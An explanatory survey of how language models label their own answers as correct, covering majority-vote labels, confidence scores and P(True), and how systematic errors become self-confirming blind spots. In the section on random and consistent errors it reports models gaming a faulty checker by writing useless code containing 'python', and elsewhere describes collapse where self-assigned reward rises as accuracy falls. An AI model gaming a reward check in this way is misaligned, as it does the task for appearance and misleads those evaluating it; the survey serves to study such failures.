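# Self-labelling of correctness by language models, and how a model's blind spots enter its labels

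## What a correctness label is, and what it means for a model to supply its own

A correctness label records whether an answer is right. It is usually "correct" or "incorrect", stored as 1 or 0, though some methods give a score in between. In most of machine learning, the label comes from a source outside the system that produced the answer, such as an answer key, a human annotator, or a program that checks proofs. A language model (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can also label its own answers.

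A *self-label* is a verdict or score on a model's answer that comes from the model's own outputs or internal states. *Ground truth* is the answer's correctness as determined by something outside the model. Self-labels are easy to produce, even for questions with no answer key. But whatever led a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. The central problem is therefore to tell when a self-label tracks the truth and not just what the model was going to answer anyway.

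Outside labels have errors too. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a study of document retrieval failures in question answering, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each free-text answer meant the same as a reference answer. A model from a different family then re-marked the saved answers and agreed on 92–99% of them. The marking model at least had a reference answer for comparison, which a model lacks when it labels its own answers.

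### What people use the labels for

The most direct use of correctness labels is in training, where an optimiser raises the probability of answers labelled 1 and lowers the probability of the rest. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works this way. A correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls RLVR central to recent breakthroughs in reasoning.

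People also use the labels to train models that judge correctness. Such a model can be a verifier, which reads an answer and predicts whether it is right, or a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). The verifier in *HIVE* (2026) detects false statements by language models. It learns from labels assigned by a 7-billion-parameter model, which gave an answer a 1 only if it meant the same as one of the reference answers, and gave doubtful cases a 0.

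*MILES* (2026) uses no reference answers. GPT-4.1-mini answers a question several times, and an attempt counts as correct if it matches the model's consensus answer. The labels from confident cases then train the components that select stored instructions. Retraining on only the truly correct attempts made no statistically detectable difference on a set of competition mathematics problems, so the wrong self-labels did little harm, at least in that setting.

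The remaining use is to estimate accuracy by counting the share of answers marked correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark of 54 directories, 15 of which had reference labels supplied by humans. For the other 39, the researchers tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used it to label them, because "the alternative was having no benchmark at all". A high score on most of that benchmark therefore means agreement with a model's labels.

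### Where self-labels come from

He and colleagues give two reasons for wanting labels without annotators. One is cost, since further progress requires harder questions, which need more expensive markers. The other is that models are reaching or passing human expertise in some specialised fields, where a person who cannot solve a problem often cannot reliably mark an answer to it.

A self-label can come from any of five sources. Agreement labels mark an answer as correct if it matches the most common of several answers to the same question. Confidence labels use the probability that the model gave to its own words, on the assumption that probable answers are more often right. For a *self-judgement*, the model is asked whether its answer is correct, and the label is either its yes or no or the probability it gives to the word "true". *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*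 (2026) reports that this last method, called P(True), is unreliable on smaller models. Activation labels are read from the network's internal activations instead of its words. Coherence labels are assigned to a whole dataset at once by a search procedure that looks for the set of labels that fit together best, for instance without marking both a claim and its denial as correct.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, survey many such signals and set apart the external ones, such as the result of compiling a program. Any errors a compiler makes do not come from the model's misunderstanding of the task.

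### Samples, rewards and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a raw score $z_i$ to every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The lower the *temperature* $T$, the more the draws concentrate on the top-scoring token. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers. The model's probability for an answer is the total probability of all the texts that end in that answer. This sum has too many terms to compute, so researchers estimate it by drawing several samples and counting how often the answer appears. In this literature, a model's "belief" often means only the answer with the highest probability.

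Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many full stops the string ".!..!..!" contains, and it answered 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, answered 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The string has five. A *majority-vote label* treats the most frequent final answer among several samples as correct, so here it would mark Llama's four wrong answers as correct and its only right one as wrong.

The wrong label could be due to *sampling error*. With only five draws, 3 may have been the most common answer by luck, and this kind of error shrinks as the number of draws grows. It could also be due to *systematic error*, meaning that 3 is Llama's most probable answer. In that case, even a thousand draws would only make the wrong label more certain.

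Two measures of quality also give different results on this example. *Label accuracy* is the share of self-labels that match ground truth. GPT-4o's single consensus label, "the answer is 3", is wrong, so it scores 0 out of 1. *Reward accuracy* is the share of individual training rewards that match those the true answer would have given. Here it is 2 out of 5, because the two samples that said 4 correctly receive no reward. Both measures require ground truth. Where no full answer key exists, researchers can measure the error of the self-labels by comparing a small set of answers, called an *audit sample*, with ground truth.

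In reinforcement learning, correctness labels serve as rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the formula that most current work uses. The model answers one question several times, answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, and its "advantage" is $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{standard deviation}$, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over that group of answers. If one of four answers is labelled 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The answer labelled 1 gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If all four answers have the same label, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

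This formula depends on the truth only through the marks. When the marks are self-labels, training usually moves probability towards answers the model already preferred, which is called *sharpening*. Sharpening can end in *collapse*, where the self-assigned reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls.

Some self-labels are scores, which need a cut-off to become a yes or no. To compare scores without choosing a cut-off, researchers use *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so scores that are all far too high can still have an excellent AUROC.

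### Self-training before language models

Classifiers that label their own training data, and worries about them, predate language models by decades. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, wanted a program to decide which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. Tagging a set of about 37,000 sentences by hand had taken three years.

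Yarowsky started with 7,538 untagged uses of "plant" and used two clue words to label 188 of them. The 82 uses found with "life" were labelled as living plants, and the 106 found with "manufacturing" as factories. A simple classifier trained on these examples, labelled the rest, and added the labels it gave a high probability to its training set. It repeated this until the labels stopped changing. Accuracy averaged 90.6% across twelve ambiguous words when the program started from two clue words for each. The average rose to 96.5% when the clues came from whole dictionary definitions and the program also used a rule that a word tends to keep one sense throughout a document. A classifier trained on hand-tagged data, without that rule, averaged 96.1%.

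Yarowsky's method worked because language is redundant. A sentence often contains several clues to the same sense of a word, so other clues tend to contradict a wrong label, which is then dropped. Yarowsky noticed that this could fail if a strong but misleading clue became "entrenched" as a sign of the wrong sense. To counter this, he periodically widened the window of surrounding words and randomly changed the probability threshold.

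Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the method to deep neural networks and gave it its common name. A pseudo-label is the class to which the network currently gives the highest probability, treated as the true class. Lee recomputed these labels at every update and gave them more weight as training went on, because early guesses are poor. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error from 21.89% to 16.15%.

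Lee also explained that the gain arises because training a network on its own top guess has the same effect as rewarding certainty. This helps if the classes form well-separated clusters, because the regions where the network is certain then match real classes. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) uses the term "self-sharpening" for methods in which a single model makes its own labels this way, and He and colleagues trace today's confidence-based rewards to the same idea.

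If the assumption fails, the network learns its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels *confirmation bias*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling helped only when the network was already mostly right. With 500 true labels, it left an error of 52.44%, compared with about 44% for a network of the same design that ignored the unlabelled photographs. (The set-ups differ somewhat, so the gap is approximate.) With 4,000 true labels, the error was 11.40% with pseudo-labels and about 19% without.

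The network also became more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on. Two changes brought the 52.44% down to 13.68%. One blended pairs of images and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence. The other put at least 16 truly labelled images into every batch of 100. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias gets worse as true labels get scarcer.

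### Random errors and consistent errors

Wrong labels do not always do damage. Suppose two files each contain 100 arithmetic items, ten of each of ten types, such as additions with a carry and divisions with a remainder. Each item has an answer and a correctness label. In each file, 90 of the labels are right and 10 are wrong.

In the first file, someone flipped ten marks at random. On average, each type has one wrong mark and nine right ones, and the chance that any type has half or more of its marks wrong is under 1%. The errors share no pattern, so they don't bias a learner toward any particular wrong rule. A learner that looks for the rule that fits most of the marks within each type will still find the correct one.

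In the second file, all ten errors fall on one type, expressions that mix addition and multiplication. The answers there come from working strictly left to right, so 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20 instead of 14, and all of them are marked "correct". Nothing in the file contradicts them, so a learner that fits the file well will learn to work left to right. Label accuracy is 90% in both files, but more data makes the difference between them clearer. With 1,000 items, the share of wrong marks within each type in the first file gets closer to one in ten, while in the second file all 100 mixed expressions have answers that follow the false rule and are marked "correct".

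Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested an extreme version of the first kind of file. They added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled image of a digit, and the network still classified 91% of a clean test set correctly. They argue that the random labels roughly cancel out, leaving a faint signal that the network can learn from a large enough dataset, provided the correct label stays the most frequent one. In their experiments, though, errors could depend on which digit an image showed but not on the particular image.

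Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, dropped that restriction. They prove that, for uniformly random flips among $c$ classes, an ideal classifier stays accurate until the share of wrong labels reaches $(c-1)/c$. That is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, such as "correct" and "incorrect". This threshold does not apply when errors concentrate on particular inputs. In synthetic data, the worst pattern lowered accuracy markedly with only 10% of labels wrong. This pattern put the wrong labels on the items whose true class was clearest, where a block of them creates a false boundary between classes. On real photographs the difference was smaller and varied across training methods, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

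Language models show the same contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal sums with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models started writing useless code, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero.

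Those errors depended on a word the models could learn to produce. Self-labelling is closer to another case that Gupta and Joshi review, in which the wrong labels were a model's own wrong answers. In that case, the average loss across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 percentage points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. A small average loss can hide a large loss on one type of problem, as in the second arithmetic file, where nine types are untouched and one is lost.

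A tired annotator produces roughly random flips, but a model that marks its own work is more likely to produce the second file. If it works left to right when it answers, it may well do so again when it checks. Its samples will then agree on 20, and its confidence in 20 will be high. The mixed expressions are now a *blind spot*, a class of inputs on which the model is wrong but reliably labels itself right. The labels alone don't show which tenth of them is false. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out that training with a reward built on such agreement reinforces the error.

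## Labelling by agreement among samples

A model without an answer key can answer the same question many times and use its most common answer as the key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a training method on this idea, called test-time reinforcement learning. Its labelling rule has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ answers to the question from the model.
2. Extract the final answer from each one, such as the number at the end of a worked solution.
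3. Group the final answers that mean the same thing.
4. Take the largest group as the majority-vote label.
5. Give each of the $m$ answers a 1 if its final answer matches the label and a 0 if it doesn't.

Zuo and colleagues draw 64 answers for the vote and train on 32 of them. The vote counts only final answers, so a flawed solution that ends in the majority answer gets a 1. The rule also produces a label even when agreement is weak. In the published code, a tie goes to whichever answer came first, so if all 64 answers differ, the first one becomes the label.

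### Grouping answers by meaning

The third step is easy when the answers are numbers but harder with free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treated two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, given the question. They tested for entailment with a small language model trained to recognise it. When they checked the model against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

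As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the grouping, the program takes one answer at a time, compares it with the existing groups, and starts a new group if it finds no two-way entailment.

Kuhn and colleagues used the groups to compute *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. If $p_c$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two, with a total probability of 0.9, lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how consistent the model's answers are. On a set of trivia questions, ten samples fell into 1.89 groups on average when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it didn't.

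Semantic entropy gives one score per question, whereas the majority vote marks each answer separately. It can still act as a self-label, with low entropy taken as a sign that the answer is right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording. A simpler version, which only counts how many samples share each meaning, did about as well and needs no access to the model's probabilities.

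This method can catch only arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues write that it does not help when a model's outputs are "systematically bad", for instance because the model learned a common misconception. They argue that arbitrary errors must be a large share of the total, since the score predicts errors of all kinds fairly well. But their models date from 2023 and earlier, and the share may be different in newer ones.

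Mistakes in the grouping can change the label. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998", and the program put them in separate groups. If three of ten samples were "1998", three were "1 October 1998" and four were "1999", this strict grouping would make 1999 the label, even though six samples agree on 1998. Grouping that is too loose counts different answers as agreement.

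Another way to group answers is to turn each one into a vector and group the vectors that lie close together, as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three methods with groups made by a human: vector grouping, entailment judged by a large model, and entailment judged by a small model. Scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, and no method was best on every measure.

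Whole paragraphs need another step, because two paragraphs can agree on one claim and disagree on the next. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then scored the claim by the entropy of the new answers and the original claim taken together.

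### Sampling error and systematic error in the vote

Even when the answers are grouped perfectly, the largest group can be wrong, either because the samples are unrepresentative by chance or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors exactly for questions with two possible answers.

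Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is correct, and let $m$ be odd so that there are no ties. Define $B$ as 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong ($\rho < 1/2$) and 0 if it is right. Define $V_m$ as the probability that the majority of $m$ samples differs from the model's more probable answer. Then the probability $U_m$ that the majority-vote label is wrong is

$$U_m = B + (1 - 2B)\,V_m.$$

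When $B = 0$, this gives $U_m = V_m$, so the label is wrong only if the draw was unlucky. When $B = 1$, it gives $U_m = 1 - V_m$, so the label is *right* only if the draw was unlucky. $V_m$ measures sampling error and $B$ marks systematic error.

Only $V_m$ depends on the number of samples, and it shrinks fast:

$$V_m \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of many independent draws differs from its expected value by at least a given amount. The expected share of correct samples is $\rho$. For the majority to flip, the observed share has to reach the other side of one half, so it must differ from $\rho$ by at least $|\rho - 1/2|$.

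Take $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.6$. The label is right if three, four or five of the samples are right, which has a probability of

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ the same sum gives the probability that the label is wrong. So five samples give a correct label 68% of the time in the first case and a wrong one 68% of the time in the second. More samples push the two cases further apart:

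| Samples | Label right if $\rho = 0.6$ | Label right if $\rho = 0.4$ | Upper bound on $V_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 90% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 13% |

The bound is loose for small $m$, but it gives the correct trend as $m$ grows. With 101 samples, the vote is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second.

Average label accuracy can rise with more samples even as accuracy falls on some of the questions. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on 30. Expected label accuracy over all 100 rises from 57% with 5 samples to 64% with 25 and 69% with 101, but over the same range it falls from 32% to 2% on the 30 questions where $\rho$ is 0.4. Expected accuracy over all 100 cannot pass 70% with any number of samples. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on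 every question, the average label error with $m$ samples is within $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$ of the share of questions on which the model's more probable answer is wrong.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win with much less than half the vote. If it has a probability of 0.3 and no wrong answer has more than 0.1, the vote will select it given enough samples. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that voting amplifies whichever answer is most probable, right or wrong. It also finds that the vote settles faster when the errors are spread over many wrong answers.

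### Why the samples cannot reveal a wrong majority

Wang and colleagues hold that systematic error cannot in general be identified without outside supervision. Suppose, in the two-answer case, that a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. More samples improve the label if A is correct ($\rho = 0.6$) and make it worse if B is correct ($\rho = 0.4$). But the samples have the same distribution in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. Assuming that the model is usually right on questions of this kind would decide between them, but that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the samples.

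Their own remedy therefore addresses only sampling error. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Here the preferred answer is the one that matches the label. For each question the method computes $\kappa$, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. When $\kappa$ is low, resampling might well have produced a different label, so the method puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks in the preferred order, which tends to make the update smaller. When $\kappa$ is high, it weights the pairs more evenly and the update can be larger.

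The adjustment seems to help. With one 3-billion-parameter model on 83 competition problems, accuracy after training was 45.8% with it and 42.0% without it. The full method matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But if 95% of the samples share a wrong answer, that answer has a high $\kappa$, so the method treats it as a reliable label. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, nearly all the labels were wrong from the start, yet agreement rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

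### Choosing the number of samples and the temperature

The bound gives a rough estimate of how many samples a stable label needs. It guarantees that $V_m$ is at most 5% with 150 samples when $\rho = 0.6$ and with 600 when $\rho = 0.55$, because halving the distance between $\rho$ and one half quadruples the number required. Fewer samples are actually needed, but the number is still large when $\rho$ is near one half. At $\rho = 0.51$, a vote of 101 samples picks the less probable answer about 42% of the time.

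In practice researchers use far fewer samples. Wang and colleagues train with 32 per question. They compared 16, 32 and 64, and the larger numbers gave steadier labels. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough for semantic entropy, which only has to rank questions by how much the answers vary.

At these sample sizes, a vote cannot guarantee that the winning answer is even the model's most probable one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that stops sampling once it is certain enough that the leading answer is the most probable. With an allowed error of 5%, the rule cannot stop before the 53rd sample, even if every sample agrees. The paper's budget was 20 samples per question, so the rule never stopped sampling early. According to *BARS* (2026), a guaranteed answer takes between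 a hundred and a thousand times as many samples as an ordinary vote. Even then, the model's most probable answer could be wrong, because the guarantee covers only sampling error.

Temperature matters too. The samples are nearly identical if it is very low, so their agreement carries little information, and more of them are bad answers if it is very high. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC from a temperature of 0.5, between these extremes. Zuo and colleagues use 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for some, including the mathematics models they study most closely.

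A lower temperature can also make a wrong majority look stronger. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.31 and 0.69. The samples now agree more often on the wrong answer, although the model itself has not changed. The effect is less predictable with longer solutions, because many different texts lead to the same final answer and changing the temperature can alter which answer is most common.

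### How rewards can be right when the label is wrong

Training on majority-vote labels can improve a model on hard questions even when many of the labels are wrong. Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, and its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but reward accuracy was 92%.

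Zuo and colleagues attribute the gap to "lucky hits". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it still does when the label is also wrong, as long as the two differ. Suppose a model draws eight samples for a problem whose correct answer is 10. Three samples give 12, and the other five give 7, 9, 15, 18 and 31. The label is 12, which is wrong, so label accuracy on this problem is zero. The three samples that gave 12 wrongly get a reward of 1, but the other five get 0, so five of the eight rewards are right.

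In general, suppose the label is wrong, a share $w$ of the samples matches it, and a share $c$ is correct. The matching samples get a reward of 1 instead of 0 and the correct ones get 0 instead of 1, so reward accuracy is $1 - w - c$. It is high when the model is rarely right and its errors are scattered, as on AIME 2024, where the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's answers. The two reported figures are also consistent with each other. If every reward is right wherever the label is right, then the 8% of rewards that were wrong all fell on the 63% of problems with wrong labels, where they made up about 13% of the rewards.

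Reward accuracy can make the method look better than it is, though. In the example with eight samples, a rule that gave every sample a 0 would score eight out of eight, and the model would learn nothing from it. On AIME 2024, the untrained model was right about 13% of the time (in a test at a lower temperature than the training used), so the same rule would have scored about 87%. The method's 92% is only about five points higher.

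Under the advantage formula given earlier, the three samples that said 12, which were rewarded 1, get an advantage of +1.29 each, and the others get −0.77. Training therefore makes 12 more likely, even though most of the rewards were right. The advantage of each rewarded sample is also larger when fewer samples agree. If a share $f$ of the samples matches the label, each of them gets $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 0.33 at 90% agreement and 2.24 at 16.6%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that a weak and wrong majority can therefore pull a model quickly towards a false answer.

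The lucky hit disappears when the wrong answers cluster. In the earlier example of 2 + 3 × 4, if six of eight samples work from left to right and give 20, and the other two give 14, the label is 20. The six wrong samples get a reward of 1 and the two correct ones get 0, so all eight rewards are wrong. With only two possible answers, this happens every time the label is wrong, because every sample either matches the wrong label or is correct. Multiple-choice questions come close to this because they have few wrong options.

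*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder. How much damage they do depends on whether the model's wrong samples on those questions give different answers or the same one, and label accuracy alone does not measure this.

### Keeping only the questions with high agreement

One precaution is to use a label only when enough of the samples agree on it. *MILES* does this with ten samples per question. It sets the agreement threshold slightly below the model's accuracy on a small validation set, so it needs an answer key for that set, though not for the questions it labels. The table gives its results for GPT-4.1-mini on three sets of competition mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. The last column is derived from the others and is approximate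 because the accuracy on all questions is an average over several runs.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Label accuracy, kept questions | Label accuracy, all questions | Wrong labels that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 89.2% | 14 of about 54 |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 59.7% | 1 of about 12 |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 53.7% | 4 of about 14 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 72.0% | 32 of about 55 |
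| MMLU-Pro Physics | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 83.0% | 21 of about 34 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 72.3% | 28 of about 55 |

The labels on the kept questions are more accurate on every benchmark, but the size of the gain varies a lot. The threshold removed at least seven in ten of the wrong labels on the mathematics problems, but left about half or more of them on the multiple-choice questions. A likely explanation is that samples share errors more often on the multiple-choice questions, either because there are few options or because the model lacks a fact that resampling can't supply. The share of questions kept is a less likely explanation. It was larger for the multiple-choice questions than for the two AIME sets, but MATH-500 kept about as large a share as the multiple-choice sets and still lost three quarters of its wrong labels.

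A threshold also has the drawback of discarding questions. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model write reworded versions of a question and train on them, but only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of its samples agree on an answer. The upper limit excludes questions that are too easy for the model to learn from. With these limits, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90.3% on MATH-500. Without the lower limit it reached 86.4%, as expected if weak majorities give bad labels. But raising the lower limit to 25% also reduced the score by about four points, although the labels should have been cleaner. The loss of training questions may have outweighed the benefit of cleaner labels, or the results may vary from run to run.

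*What If Consensus Lies?* accepts a label only if the most common answer has a large share of the vote and is well ahead of the next one. For the remaining questions, it rewards no answer and only trains the model to avoid answers that look wrong.

None of these thresholds removes a wrong answer that nearly all the samples share. In *MILES*, such answers did little harm. On AIME 2025, four of the 17 confident labels were wrong. Final accuracy was 60.33% with those four problems in the training data and 60.00% without them.

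One reason is that the system breaks solutions into steps and stores general advice drawn from similar steps, such as simplifying an expression by substitution. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain sound steps. Raters who did not know which answers were right scored the correctness of individual steps from 0 to 2. Steps averaged 1.85 in confident answers that were right and 1.40 in confident answers that were wrong.

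The finding is based on four wrong labels, one model and one benchmark. *MILES* leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so a wrong label can affect which advice the model receives but cannot train it to favour the wrong answer. In TTRL, each wrong majority updates the weights to make the wrong answer more probable, and the updated model then generates the next set of votes.

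## Labelling by the model's confidence and by its own verdict

A majority vote needs many answers to each question, but a model can also label a single answer. The label can come from the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer, or from the model's response to a second prompt about whether the answer is right.

### Confidence from output probabilities

At step $t$, a model gives a probability $\pi_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the token it actually wrote, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $L$ the length of the answer in tokens. He and colleagues list several ways to turn these numbers into a confidence score:

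- *Sequence probability* is the product $\prod_t p_t$, the chance of drawing exactly this text.
- *Mean log-probability* is $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \ln p_t$, the logarithm of that product divided by the length.
- *Token entropy* at one step is $H_t = -\sum_v \pi_t(v)\ln \pi_t(v)$, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. The score is the negative average, $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H_t$.
- *Self-certainty* is the average distance of $\pi_t$ from a uniform distribution. At one step the distance is $-\ln V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \ln \pi_t(v)$, which is 0 when all tokens are equally probable.

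Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and does arithmetic from left to right. It answers 2 + 3 × 4 with the three tokens "=", "20" and ".".

| Step | "=" | "14" | "20" | "." | Token written | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | "=" | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | "20" | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | "." | 0.17 | 2.08 |

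The sequence probability is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.41, and the mean log-probability is −0.30. The average entropy is 0.69 and the average self-certainty is 1.02. If the model had written the correct "14" at the second step, with the third step unchanged, the sequence probability would have been 0.20 and the mean log-probability −0.53. A cut-off of 0.3 on the sequence probability therefore labels the wrong answer "correct" and the right one "incorrect".

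Token entropy and self-certainty give the two answers identical scores, because both depend on the whole distribution at a step, not on which token the model drew. The first step is slightly more certain than the second by entropy, but less certain by self-certainty. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so it rises when the model gives unlikely tokens even lower probability, as it does with "=" and "." at the second step.

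All these scores reward things other than correctness. Sequence probability, for example, favours short answers, because each further token multiplies it by a number below 1. A careless solution of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each scores 0.077. A careful one of 500 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each scores 0.0066, about a twelfth as much, although each of its tokens was more probable. When He and colleagues used sequence probability as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its answers became too short.

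Dividing by the length removes this advantage but lets a model raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict. If the model in the example adds thirty more full stops, each with the same distribution as the last, its average entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.22, though the answer is no better. He and colleagues suggest averaging log-probabilities as a likely fix for the bias towards short answers, but in their own experiments, rewards based on mean log-probability and on token entropy both led to repetitive text. Self-certainty worked for longer, but all their confidence rewards ended in collapse or decline.

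Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* against reading such scores as probabilities of correctness without calibration or outside evidence. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Sequence probabilities don't match accuracy in this way, partly because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", each get only part of that answer's probability.

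Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by listing the possible answers and having the model choose a letter. In this format, their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. Models further trained on human feedback also looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

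A model can be well calibrated on average and still have a blind spot. If it gives 1,000 answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and 900 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. But the 100 errors could be its answers to all the expressions that mix addition and multiplication, in which case it is wrong on every such expression despite its confidence of 0.9.

### Asking the model for a verdict

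Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), the usual form of self-judgement. After proposing an answer, the model gets a second prompt with the question and that answer, and must say whether the answer is true or false. If the model proposes 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 and then gives "True" a probability of 0.88, a cut-off of 0.5 labels this wrong answer "correct". The score is the probability of one word, so the answer's length no longer changes it automatically.

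"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and story completion. P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true, separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers overall. P(True) worked better when the prompt first showed the model many of its own samples for the same question. However, the models tended to rate their own samples as more plausible, which made the task harder.

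P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. The examples barely improved AUROC. They came from the test set, so the better-calibrated version used some outside information.

A model can also state its confidence as a number. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two reasoning models (models trained to write out their thinking before they answer) to give a confidence score from 1 to 100 with each answer. One of them, Qwen3-14B, gave a score of 85 when it incorrectly named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture.

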